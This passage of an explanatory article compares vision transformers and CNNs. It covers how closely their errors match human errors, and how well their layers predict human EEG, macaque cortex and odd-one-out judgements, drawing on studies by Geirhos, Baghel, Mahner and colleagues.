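A model can come to rely more on shape without making more human-like errors. When Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet on images with blur, noise and distorted colours, its shape bias increased but its error consistency with people fell. The ViT's error consistency did not change significantly.

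Geirhos, Narayanappa and Mitzkus (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images, in 85,120 trials, and compared their results with those of a wide range of networks, including ViTs. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets but still made different errors. In many cases, training a network on 10 to 1,000 times as many images made its errors more like people's. If a ViT trained on a huge dataset is compared with a CNN trained on ImageNet-1k, this effect of the training data could easily be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

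Comparing two networks by their agreement with people is also indirect. If a ViT and a CNN both have a kappa of 0.1 with people, they may agree closely with each other or hardly at all. Computing kappa between the two networks, with matched training, would show more directly whether they share errors.

### Predicting brain responses

Neuroscientists also compare networks by how well they predict brain responses. They show people or monkeys a set of images, record the brain's responses, and fit a regression that predicts those responses from a network's outputs. If the predictions are accurate on new images, the network contains information related to what the brain represents.

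Conwell, Prince and colleagues compared many networks with human brain scans in 2024. CNNs and ViTs with matched training predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well, according to a description of the results in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026).

Baghel and colleagues tested how well six CNNs and two ViTs predict people's brain responses to images. They used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp every few milliseconds, and analysed the responses of ten people to 200 test images. With all layers combined, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.66 to 0.68 for the CNNs, and at 0.64 and 0.66 for the ViTs. These differences are small compared with the margins of about 0.05 on each score. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest CNN in the study, scored highest.

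The two families differed more in their deeper layers. In CNNs, the early layers predicted brain responses best and the last layers did much worse. The ViTs' later layers kept more of their predictive power, especially for responses more than 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. Baghel and colleagues attribute this to attention and to the ViTs' training objectives, which did not involve classifying images.

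Part of the difference probably comes from how much spatial detail the regression received. The best ViT results used every patch token, whereas the last layers of the CNNs had already condensed the image into a single vector. When the regression received only the class token, the ViTs' overall correlation fell to about 0.48. But Baghel and colleagues report that even with only the class token, the CLIP-trained ViT predicted late brain activity better than its CNN counterpart, so spatial detail may not explain the whole difference.

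Two networks can give equal predictions without sharing features, because the regression can pick out different useful information from each. Evidence about particular dimensions is more informative. Mahner and colleagues report that earlier work, including Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), found that structure shared by many networks matches human brain responses better than structure specific to one network. Consistent with this, they found that across the 162 networks, a network's universality correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects.

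It had a similar correlation, 0.76, with how well a network predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues also split each network's dimensions in half. The more universal half predicted 42% of these choices and the more specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The dimensions that networks share therefore match human judgements somewhat better than the more specific ones do.
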